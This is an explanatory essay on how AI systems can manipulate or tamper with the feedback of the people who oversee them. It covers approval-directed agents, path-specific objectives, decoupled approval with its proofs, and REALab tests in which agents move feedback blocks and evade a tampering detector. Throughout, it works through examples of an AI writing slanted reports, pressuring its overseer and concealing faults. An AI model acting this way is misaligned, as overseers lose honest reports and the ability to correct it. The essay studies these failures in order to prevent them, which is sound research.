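In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 it gets by leaving him alone. Judging everything by his initial wishes prevents this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one.

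The initial standard can also push people away from their initial state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable.

The closest analogue of the counterfactual design scores each step by the wishes the person would have had if the system had done nothing. It lets people change their minds without rewarding the system for changing them. But Derek, left to himself, would go on longing to be a poet, so this standard leads to the same unhappy result. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people improve their wishes more than they would have improved anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most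 cautious requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to prefer its policy to inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that standard.

They suspect that no formal standard can settle the matter, because the same mathematics fits stories where the influence seems sinister and others where it seems welcome. This is a serious problem for treating wishes as a hidden fact, because if an assistant can change what Hugh wants, even a perfect likelihood won't determine which of his possible wishes it should serve.

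Later work tends to limit how much a system influences a person rather than look for the right version of that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes bounds on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, where personalized assistants that aim at each user's current preferences may not keep up with changes in society.

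### Leaving some routes of influence out of the score

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to change people without deciding what people ought to want. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if, like political beliefs, it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm others by deliberately influencing. The agent assumes that the delicate part, *Z*, develops as it would have under some default action, and scores each action by its effects on everything else.

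Their agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent does this and then takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent calculates as if the person would still be on the path after being pushed, so the short way seems worthless and it takes the long way. The agent has no incentive to change the delicate part, but it can still make use of changes. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent updates the position and takes the short way.

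Hugh's state of mind could be the delicate part in the broken backups case. If the default action is to send him the raw logs, the assistant would score a misleading summary by the rating Hugh would give if he had read the logs, which is 2 instead of 9. But the assistant would get no credit for a clear explanation that raised its rating by helping him understand the work, since that too acts through his state of mind.

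Farquhar and colleagues show that several other designs are special cases of this one. In counterfactual reward, the delicate part is the reward function and the default is π<sup>safe</sup>. Judging plans by the present evaluator means holding the reward function at its current value. To use the general version, designers need a simulation or further assumptions, because they can't learn from experiments alone what the delicate part would have done over several steps.

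Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed what its users liked.

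## Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent, Arthur, that only has to predict how its overseer, Hugh, would rate the things it could do next. This is a more modest task than that of an assistant that treats Hugh's wishes as a hidden fact, which has to work out what he wants from the world and then decide for itself how to bring it about. The company's assistant can take Arthur's role.

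### Arthur's rule

Before each step, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate every available action if he thought about it for a long time. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent does whatever it expects to bring about some outcome. In practice, Hugh seldom has to rate anything. He could be at the beach while a hundred copies of Arthur act on their estimates of what he would say.

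A standard reinforcement learner with Hugh's ratings as its rewards would maximize his future approval, which is a different thing. Let *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) be the rating Hugh would give action *a* at step *t*. The two agents choose the action with the highest value of these sums:

- approval-directed agent: E[*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*)]
- maximizer of future approval: E[*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) + *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + … | *a*]

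Suppose Arthur can spend today repairing software or flattering Hugh. Hugh would rate the repairs 7 and the flattery 4, but flattery would improve his mood enough that he would rate each of the next ten days' work 8 instead of 7. The ratings total 84 with flattery and 77 with repairs, so the maximizer flatters him. The approval-directed agent compares only today's ratings, 4 and 7, and repairs the software.

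Arthur can still act with next year in mind, because Hugh would rate a quick repair lower today if he expected it to cause trouble later.

Rating actions is also easier for Hugh than rating outcomes. An overseer who told Arthur which outcomes are good would need, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano considers this overkill for agents that don't have to think that far ahead, and judging a letter to a customer doesn't require it.

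Approval direction also commits the designers to less. A present-evaluator agent that plans for changes will defend its evaluator, including the evaluator's mistakes. Arthur, by contrast, will let Hugh replace its rating model, or will search its own design for flaws, whenever Hugh would rate doing so highly. The designers don't have to anticipate every situation, because Arthur will do what Hugh would approve of when the situation arises. Arthur is therefore only as stable as Hugh wants it to be, and it would turn itself into another kind of agent if he would approve of that change.

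### How Hugh should rate a risk

Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple cases he can give the best action a rating of 1 and every other action a 0. Christiano shows that such ratings fail when Arthur is uncertain about something Hugh knows.

Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a detour. So it drives across, because a needless detour and a fatal crash would both be rated 0.

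Hugh can avoid this by rating the decision based on what Arthur knew. A short detour is worth taking to avoid a 1% chance of a crash, so Hugh gives a low rating to driving across the bridge, even if it holds, unless Arthur knew that it would.

Hugh can also make his ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, he might give a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Arthur then expects 0.99 from the bridge and 0.999 from the detour, so it takes the detour. The numbers have to be right, though, because if Hugh gave the detour 0.95, Arthur would still drive across the bridge.

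Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and that this is easier if he understands what possibilities Arthur is considering and why. Hugh is not a better overseer just because he knows more than Arthur. In the bridge case he does know more, and Arthur takes the risk because it is trying to match a verdict based on facts Arthur doesn't have.

### Approval of internal steps

Arthur needs to predict Hugh's ratings, and the part of it that predicts them might be goal-directed. For example, it might run whatever calculation it expects to improve its accuracy. Christiano proposes applying the same rule inside the agent, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate that choice highly.

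Christiano thinks that applying the rule to the agent's internal decisions may work better than maximizing approval of the final action alone. Hugh may rate some actions highly only because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that looks for the highest rating may find those actions. But Hugh is unlikely to approve of a search for actions he would misjudge, so an agent that follows the rule internally would not carry out the search. Christiano says such actions do not lead to "approval for approved reasons". However, Arthur must also predict Hugh's ratings of its calculations, which Hugh probably understands less well than its letters. If he would wrongly approve of a calculation, the same problem arises inside the agent.

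Arthur also can't apply the rule to every step of its own computation. To decide whether Hugh would approve of moving a number in memory, Arthur would have to move other numbers. At the lowest level it follows its program, or a rule of thumb that usually leads to approved actions. Christiano points out that goal-directed agents work this way too.

Data may be a bigger obstacle. There is far more evidence about cause and effect than about what Hugh approves of. For small internal choices, however, approval can be easier to learn than consequences. Christiano had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to prompt him for one when its prediction was uncertain.

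In 2014 he doubted that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by testing many candidates and keeping the ones that behaved well. An agent that earns approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, and the designers would have little control over how it reasoned. He later came to think that this kind of search, including gradually adjusting a neural network, could probably produce one.

### When Hugh rates carelessly

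Christiano argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the fault from anyone who might correct it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, it leaves some of its intelligence unused, which the designers can fix by trial and error.

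He makes an exception for a Hugh who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. But a careless Hugh might approve of such actions without meaning to. If Hugh gives high ratings to any report that reads well, Arthur will write reports that read well, including reports about its own failures. Those reports would hide the failures even if Arthur had no plan to hide them.

The claim that errors do little harm is more convincing when Hugh underrates good actions than when he overrates bad ones. Underrating good actions makes Arthur accomplish less, but Arthur always takes the action with the highest expected rating, so one overrated bad action may be enough to cause harm.

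Christiano also considers what happens if the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer. An intelligent impostor would have a reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise notice the mistake and fix it. Christiano thinks such an impostor is unlikely, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh will probably not produce another mind as capable as Hugh's.

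As a precaution, Hugh can sometimes give his highest rating to "ask Hugh" when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask in cases where it only thinks it knows.

### Demski's analogy

Present-evaluator agents solve the easy problem of wireheading, the incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. *Stable Pointers to Value II* also describes a "hard problem of wireheading". If an agent is supposed to make plans that a human likes, its designers have to define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever they define. This is essentially the problem of feedback tampering. Demski suggests that approval-directed agents avoid it in much the same way as present-evaluator agents avoid the easy problem.

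Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, spells out the parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent that judges plans by its present evaluator has no reason to edit the evaluator.
2. A human judgement can take the evaluator's place.
3. Therefore, an agent that judges plans by the present human's judgement has no reason to manipulate the human.

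The premise about editing is true, but such an agent may still have a reason to protect its evaluator from change. If Hugh were the evaluator, this would mean stopping him from changing his mind. A person has an advantage over a program here, because Hugh can object in advance to a plan that would stop him from reconsidering. A program that counts closed complaints gives the agent no points for keeping the program open to correction.

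However, that advantage and part of the conclusion depend on Hugh's opinions. Arthur ignores any rating that Hugh would give only after being manipulated, but this alone just makes Arthur indifferent to manipulating him. Arthur will avoid manipulation only if Hugh also disapproves of it. Byrnes writes that a plan to brainwash the human "generally" gets a low score from the human as he is now, but there may be exceptions. If Hugh is nervous about a meeting and wants Arthur to make him overconfident, Arthur has a reason to manipulate him because the present Hugh approves.

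Replacing the evaluator with human judgement raises more difficulties. Byrnes points out that one person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so a useful AI system would need far more judgements than people could supply. Its plans would also use the terms of its own model of the world, which people may not be able to read. The designers therefore need a learned substitute for Hugh, and Demski asks how they could trust it.

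Designers also have to decide which of Hugh's possible ratings the substitute should stand in for. His rating depends on what he knows and when he gives it, so "what Hugh would say" does not specify a single rating.

### Three readings of what Hugh would say

Suppose Arthur can do honest work and report it plainly, write a slanted report that makes poor work look good, or pressure Hugh until he approves of whatever it does. His ratings might be as follows:

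| Action | Now, on the plan as described | Now, knowing all Arthur knows | After the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slanted report | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressuring Hugh | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If Arthur, the agent, predicts how its overseer Hugh would rate the plan as described, it writes a slanted report. If it predicts how Hugh would rate the plan knowing everything Arthur knows, it works honestly. If it predicts the rating Hugh will give after the act, it pressures him to rate it highly.

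Nobody has tampered with Hugh when he rates the plan as described, so he is the human counterpart of an unedited program. He gives the pressure plan a 1, as Demski's analogy predicts. But he still gives the slanted report an 8, because the description leaves out the same facts as the report. An agent whose plans are judged by the present Hugh has no reason to change his judgement, but it still has a reason to misinform him. Present-evaluator agents have the same weakness when their evaluator relies on a camera.

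The ratings after the act are those of an overseer in the world, and forecasting them does not remove the incentive to pressure him.

Demski's conclusion holds for all three actions only when Hugh knows everything that Arthur knows. The slanted report then fails because it can't hide anything from him, and pressure fails because he has not yet been subjected to it. But this premise is stronger than the one about human judgement in general, since it makes the evaluator an imaginary Hugh who is far better informed than the real one. The designers can't observe the imaginary Hugh's ratings, so they can't directly check a model of them.

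Christiano's descriptions of the rating do not all match the same column. In his 2014 essay, he imagines a system that can estimate the answer to any question posed in ordinary language. It estimates what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think, which is close to the informed rating. His essay *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines the rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action instead of taking it. The action doesn't happen in this imagined case, so it can't affect him, and pressure gets a 1, but Hugh may still know only what the question tells him.

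In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs feedback, with a small chance, say 0.001%, that it must consult a person. Whatever the result, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. Christiano allows the actual feedback to arrive long after the decision. This reduces the work of oversight, because one person can then review a few decisions from thousands of machines. But if the action affects the person before they give feedback, the system is predicting a rating from the last column.

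The 2014 essay also lists hindsight among the resources the hypothetical Hugh could use. Hindsight would help him see whether a repair had worked, but if he gets it by living through the consequences, his rating will also reflect how they affected him.

Another proposal is to make the real overseer better informed. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman suggests that an AI system should need a person's approval before taking any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the system might first have to teach them some background and perhaps quiz them. A good quiz could bring Hugh's rating of the slanted report down from 8 towards 3, but Arthur should not choose the questions.

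### Learning approval from examples

Christiano is less comfortable with a version in which Arthur learns what approval means only from examples. At each time *T*, Arthur takes the action *a* that it expects to have the highest approval<sub>*T*</sub>(*a*). Hugh can later enter a value for any action at any earlier time, and Arthur updates its predictions.

If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will enter. Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner that plans to maximize its total reward. He writes that Arthur, unlike AIXI, will make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements, because it simply takes the action for which it predicts the highest approval.

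But he adds that this prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, since Hugh's later behaviour depends on what Arthur does now. If Arthur evaluates pressuring Hugh by predicting what Hugh would enter afterwards, it expects a 10 and pressures him.

Suppose instead that Arthur makes one prediction about Hugh's future state and uses it to evaluate every action. Leave out the slanted report, and assume that Hugh gives honest work a 7 in any state. If Arthur thinks it will pressure him with probability *s*, the rating it expects for pressure is

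1 × (1 − *s*) + 10 × *s* = 1 + 9*s*.

This is greater than 7 when *s* is greater than 2/3. An Arthur that expects to work honestly therefore does so, but an Arthur that is confident it will pressure Hugh also does what it predicted. The rule does not specify which prediction Arthur should start with.

Christiano describes a similar loop in which somebody other than Hugh enters false ratings. Arthur may change its behaviour as soon as it expects them, and that change may itself give the intruder the chance to enter them. Christiano considers learning from examples a promising idea, but would not want to use it when the stakes are high.

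The choice of examples matters too. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends that the overseer label decisions picked at random after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be picked, it can't behave well only on those. Random selection ensures that the labelled decisions are representative, but not that the labels are sound. If Hugh rates only what Arthur has already done, all his ratings belong in the last column, even if he picks the cases at random. Designers could instead ask him about actions that Arthur has not taken, which is the idea behind a training method called decoupled approval.

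Even honest labels can fit more than one target. Demski's example is a system that learns what "building a bridge" means from cases people have labelled. The intended meaning fits the labels, but so does "whatever people labelled as building a bridge", and more labels of the same kind can't rule it out. Arthur's examples likewise fit both "what Hugh approves of" and "whatever someone enters as Hugh's rating".

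Demski suggests asking people to classify invented cases, including some set in worlds where nobody labels anything. For example, Hugh might rate a fictional assistant that bullies a reviewer at a company that keeps no ratings. Demski would also have people give feedback on the system's hypotheses. The system would then have to explain them in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right.

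### Pride in one's honesty

Christiano and others developed the idea of approval-directed agents into a family of training methods called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Byrnes doubts that these methods would work very well, but thinks the idea may be worth saving. His evidence is that people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents when they act out of pride.

In Byrnes's example, Alex is proud of being honest. Byrnes believes that behind such pride is at least one person, whom he calls Hugh, who values honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest, even if he was sure the trick would work. Although the trick would later impress the real Hugh, the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning is appalled by it, and this counts against the plan.

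Byrnes explains this through "Approval Reward", which he hypothesizes is part of the brain's innate reward system. It gives Alex a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as honest. Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives are stronger.

Alex's imagined Hugh gives the informed rating from the middle column. He knows that the plan is a trick because Alex knows it, so Alex can't win his approval with a slanted description. People apparently consult such an imagined judge easily. But the imagined Hugh may differ from the real one, and Byrnes accepts that Alex's behaviour depends on what Alex believes his hero values.

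A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, there may be no feedback to correct it. The commenter also could not think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. People in these fields seemed to the commenter to want approval mostly from other living people.

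Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan for aligning AI, and that it didn't matter to him what people mainly do. He argued that if a few people sometimes act this way, a brain can do it, and he can try to learn how. He compared this to how the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds but built a plane that did not look like a bird. He also thinks some people live up to their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

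This is a reasonable answer to the doubt about motives, but it doesn't answer the objection about correction. Byrnes says that this kind of pride comes from a lifetime of other people's approval. If designers cut an agent off from real approval, nothing corrects the errors in its imagined overseer. But if they keep using real ratings to correct those errors, the agent may be able to influence the ratings.

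Other commenters questioned how far the comparison with people extends. One suggested that Alex might be honest partly out of prudence, since Hugh could turn against him if he discovered the trick. The commenter also asked what would happen if copies of an AI system sought approval from one another instead of from people.

A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) raised a related objection. The commenter argued that human approval is hard to game because people can't edit their own minds or easily fool others, but that an advanced AI system might be able to do both. In the same discussion, Byrnes wrote that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work for artificial general intelligence, though he has no proof that it can't.

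### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so, according to Christiano, the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In a chess game, Arthur makes the move it expects Hugh to rate highest, even if the best move is one that Hugh would never appreciate. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do exactly what he would have told it to do.

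Demski asks how approval-directed agents could compete with ones that plan ahead. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to show that Hugh, the overseer, would have no idea what it meant. Hugh can approve of methods he doesn't understand if they have worked before, but a new idea has no such record. An overseer in the world can at least wait to see whether the invention works, while a modelled overseer has to judge the idea in advance.

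Part of Christiano's answer is that the hypothetical Hugh has resources the real one lacks. He can spend far longer on each decision and use powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge much smaller steps. In chess, for example, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine, rather than its moves. If he thought carefully about each of the billions of small decisions Arthur makes every second, the resulting system could be much smarter than he is.

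But more thinking may also change the person doing it. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. Christiano considers a few hours at a desk under normal conditions much safer. A few hours may be enough to judge a software repair, but probably not to learn a new branch of physics.

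Christiano's main answer is to strengthen the overseer and the agent together. A weak overseer can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself by thinking for a long time. That agent can then help supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on up to the limit of the available technology. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, this follows from letting Hugh consult Arthur when he rates an action. Arthur's advice is itself an action, which Hugh rates with more help from Arthur. In principle, this defines an endless chain of consultations before Arthur has done anything.

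In practice, Arthur starts as a poor adviser. The company asks Hugh to rate some proposals and trains a model on his ratings. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better advice, so his ratings improve and Arthur learns from a more capable overseer. Each overseer must be able to recognize a real improvement in the next and must approve of making it.

The process also makes Hugh depend on Arthur for information. When he reads the slanted report, he could ask Arthur what it leaves out, and an honest answer would lower his rating from 8 to 3. But Arthur chooses its answers by the same rule as its other actions. If it predicts how Hugh would rate the answer as described, it may choose a slanted answer for the same reason it chose the slanted report. Better advice can therefore help Hugh judge a difficult plan only if he can already tell honest advice from advice that merely sounds good.

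One of Byrnes's commenters suggested rewarding the AI system when a simulated human understands its explanations well enough to repeat its experiments. The commenter reasoned that a system does not start with a concept like Byrnes's plasma resonances, so either it built the concept from others that may be easier to understand, or the concept is nonsense and the human should reject the plan.

Christiano wrote in 2014 that he was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. Byrnes expects agents built with IDA to be too weak to play an important part in either causing or solving the dangers of superintelligent AI.

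## Decoupled approval: feedback on actions the agent did not take

An approval-directed agent has to learn from ratings its overseer, Hugh, actually gives, and an action may affect any rating he gives after it. Hugh could rate each proposal before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for him at every step. Uesato and colleagues avoid the wait with a method called decoupled approval. At each step the agent takes one action, and Hugh rates an action the agent has picked separately. Hugh is still an overseer in the world, and the agent can still tamper with his ratings, but under certain assumptions tampering no longer favours the action that caused it.

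### A model of corrupted feedback

The method builds on a model from Kumar and colleagues, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The corrupt version adds queries, which are questions the agent can put to its overseer, and a function that may distort the answers. Each step *t* goes as follows:

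1. The agent observes the state *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, takes an action *A*<sub>*t*</sub> and submits a query *K*<sub>*t*</sub>.
2. The overseer gives the true feedback, *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = δ(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>, *K*<sub>*t*</sub>).
3. The action moves the world to a new state, *S*<sub>*t*+1</sub>.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, *D̃*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *c*(*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *K*<sub>*t*</sub>, *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

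The corruption function *c* depends on the new state, so the action can affect the feedback that follows it. For the company's assistant, the state includes the ratings database and Hugh's frame of mind. The true feedback reflects the preferences Hugh had before any manipulation, so editing the database and flattering him both count as corruption.

The reward in this model measures only how well the agent does its task, and the agent never sees that reward. The designers decide what feedback the agent learns from. In decoupled approval, each query names an action, and the feedback is the overseer's approval of that action. Approval already reflects long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes only the approval for the current step, which is itself a safeguard.

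Since no agent can learn reliably when *c* may be any function at all, Uesato and colleagues assume something milder:

*c*(*s*, *k*, *d*) = *d* + *c*<sub>*s*</sub>

The corruption adds an amount *c*<sub>*s*</sub> to the rating. This amount can depend on the state, and therefore on what the agent has just done, but not on the action named in the query.

### Why the corruption cancels

The simpler of their two algorithms adapts the policy-gradient method. As before, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The policy's adjustable parameters are θ, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The algorithm repeats these operations:

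1. Observe the current state *s*.
2. Draw an action *a* from the policy and take it, which leads to a new state *s*′.
3. Draw a query *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*.
4. Receive the observed approval, *d̃* = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*<sub>*s*′</sub>.
5. Change the parameters from θ to θ + α · *d̃* · ∇log π(*k* | *s*).

The last operation reinforces the queried action *k*, not the action *a* that the agent took. An ordinary policy-gradient method trained on approval is the same except that *k* always equals *a*.

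The proof that corruption does no harm on average takes a few lines. Leaving out α, the expected change in the parameters is

E[δ(*s*, *k*) · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*<sub>*s*′</sub> · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)].

The first term is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. In the second, *c*<sub>*s*′</sub> depends on the action and on chance, while ∇log π(*k* | *s*) depends on the query. Because the agent draws the two independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

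E[*c*<sub>*s*′</sub>] · E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)].

The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π(*k* | *s*) · ∇π(*k* | *s*) / π(*k* | *s*) = ∇ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term is left. If *k* equalled *a*, the corruption would also depend on the query, and one could not split the product this way.

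Suppose the assistant can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the observed score. Hugh's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button. With ordinary, coupled feedback, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10. With decoupled feedback, an assistant that takes each action half the time presses the button on half of all steps, whichever action Hugh is asked to rate, so the button adds an average of 5 to both ratings.

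| Action named in the query | Coupled feedback | Decoupled feedback | Decoupled, but the button raises only ratings of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pressing | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Working is now ahead by 1, the true difference, regardless of how large the bonus is or how often the assistant presses the button.

This result holds on average, so a single corrupted rating can still reinforce pressing if the assistant happens to press the button and ask about pressing on the same step. The proof also does not show that a neural network will reach the best policy, since its training can get stuck.

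### Actions that promote themselves

The last column of the table shows a kind of tampering that decoupling doesn't stop. If the button raises only the ratings of pressing, working scores 1 on every step. Pressing scores 10 whenever the assistant is pressing the button and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing" because they raise the observed feedback for queries about themselves.

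The effect of training depends on how often the assistant already presses the button. If it presses with probability *p*, the average rating for pressing is 10*p*, which is below 1 only when *p* is below 10%. Below that threshold, training makes pressing rarer, and its average rating falls further. Above it, training makes pressing more common until the assistant does little else. A larger bonus lowers the threshold. If the button were worth 1,000 points, training would make pressing rarer only if the assistant started out pressing it less than 0.1% of the time.

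Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect some guarantee would still hold if self-promoting actions were rare enough at every step, but they leave this to later work.

With a human overseer, self-promoting actions may be hard to avoid, because persuasion is usually about something in particular and affects some ratings more than others. A joke that cheers Hugh up might add a point to all his ratings, as the proof requires. But if the assistant convinces him that telling people about broken backups only worries them, he will rate concealment higher and probably rate an honest report lower.

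Hugh may also stay persuaded. On later steps, he then gives high ratings to queries about concealment whatever the assistant is doing, and training teaches the assistant to conceal faults. This happens even though the assistant has no reason to corrupt Hugh's judgement for the sake of future ratings. Each rating counts only for the action it is about, so the argument that persuaded him earns no credit for later ratings.

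### When independent draws are not enough

Uesato and colleagues also applied decoupled approval to Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This version needs a correction, because without it the agent can learn to tamper even when the corruption is the same for every query.

In the example of the button that raises all ratings, suppose the assistant takes its top-rated action 90% of the time and chooses its queries in the same way. While pressing has the higher estimate, the button adds an average of 9 points, so the estimates move towards 10 for working and 9 for pressing. Eventually working has the higher estimate. The assistant then presses only 10% of the time, and the ratings average 2 for working and 1 for pressing. But 90% of the queries are now about working, so its estimate falls quickly towards 2 while the estimate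 for pressing stays close to 9, and pressing soon has the higher estimate again.

The query and the action are independent at each step, but the same changing policy produces both over training, so queries about pressing the button tend to occur during periods when the agent is pressing it. The agent learns to press the button even though a causal influence diagram of a single step would have no path from the query to the corruption. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one can't always tell what an algorithm encourages from the feedback it receives, and has to analyse the learning process itself.

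Their correction divides each update by the probability of the query, so rare queries produce larger updates. All the estimates then move at the same average speed. They prove that, under their assumption about corruption, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval, which is enough to rank the actions correctly.

They ran each algorithm 100 times on this problem with random starting estimates, and counted the runs in which it favoured working in more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning did so in 98 runs with the correction and 15 without it, and coupled Q-learning never did. The decoupled policy-gradient algorithm succeeded in 95 runs. In the other five, it started out favouring pressing so strongly that it hardly ever tried working.

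### Scores stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test such methods in a world where agents can physically disturb their feedback. The agent moves around a simulated 3D space and collects apples. REALab stores the feedback in pairs of blocks instead of using a secure reward channel. The distance between the two blocks along one axis represents a number, which changes if the agent pushes or throws a block. Moving one block of the pair corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

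Uesato and colleagues used a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the number written to the blocks and the number the agent read from them ever differed by more than 10.

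The approval in these tests came from a neural network rather than a person. The researchers had trained the network on the same task with secure rewards. It rated each action by how much better that action was than the average available action, and it had no instructions to rate tampering poorly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
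| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The agents with ordinary approval collected apples until their route took them past a block, and then tampered with it. The decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks. An agent with secure rewards gains nothing by moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that.

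Most of the fall from 78% came from replacing rewards with approval and optimizing one step at a time. Decoupling then cut the rate from 26% to 12% for Q-learning and from 18% to 6% for policy gradients. It also improved the Q-learning agent's return, but the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 for policy gradients is too small to mean much.

Each figure is an average over only two training runs with different random seeds. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where three runs varied by 20 points. The detector's 84% is therefore not clearly worse than 78%.

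In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3%, whether or not their feedback was decoupled. The simulated approver had learned to penalize tampering in this task, so the task is weak evidence about decoupling. Decoupling made a clearer difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, where the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80% of the approver's own return in every world and the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

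REALab hardly tests the method where it is weakest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use the blocks to shift all its feedback by a constant or to disturb one reading, but not to permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. An agent can also complete the tasks without discovering that the blocks move. In several experiments, the researchers had to put the blocks closer to the apples before agents learned to tamper. Hugh's assistant, however, has to deal with Hugh to do its job, so it will come across ways to influence him as it works. Kumar and colleagues would be extremely wary of using a method that fails in REALab, but they don't take success there as proof that a method is safe.

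### A detector that the agent learned to evade

The detector in the Unlock Door tests was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. Uesato and colleagues reduced the agent's reward by more as the predicted probability of tampering rose, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%. They first tested the detector on a standard agent that was not in its training data, and it caught every episode of tampering. It also reduced tampering by the agent with secure rewards from 6% to 2%.

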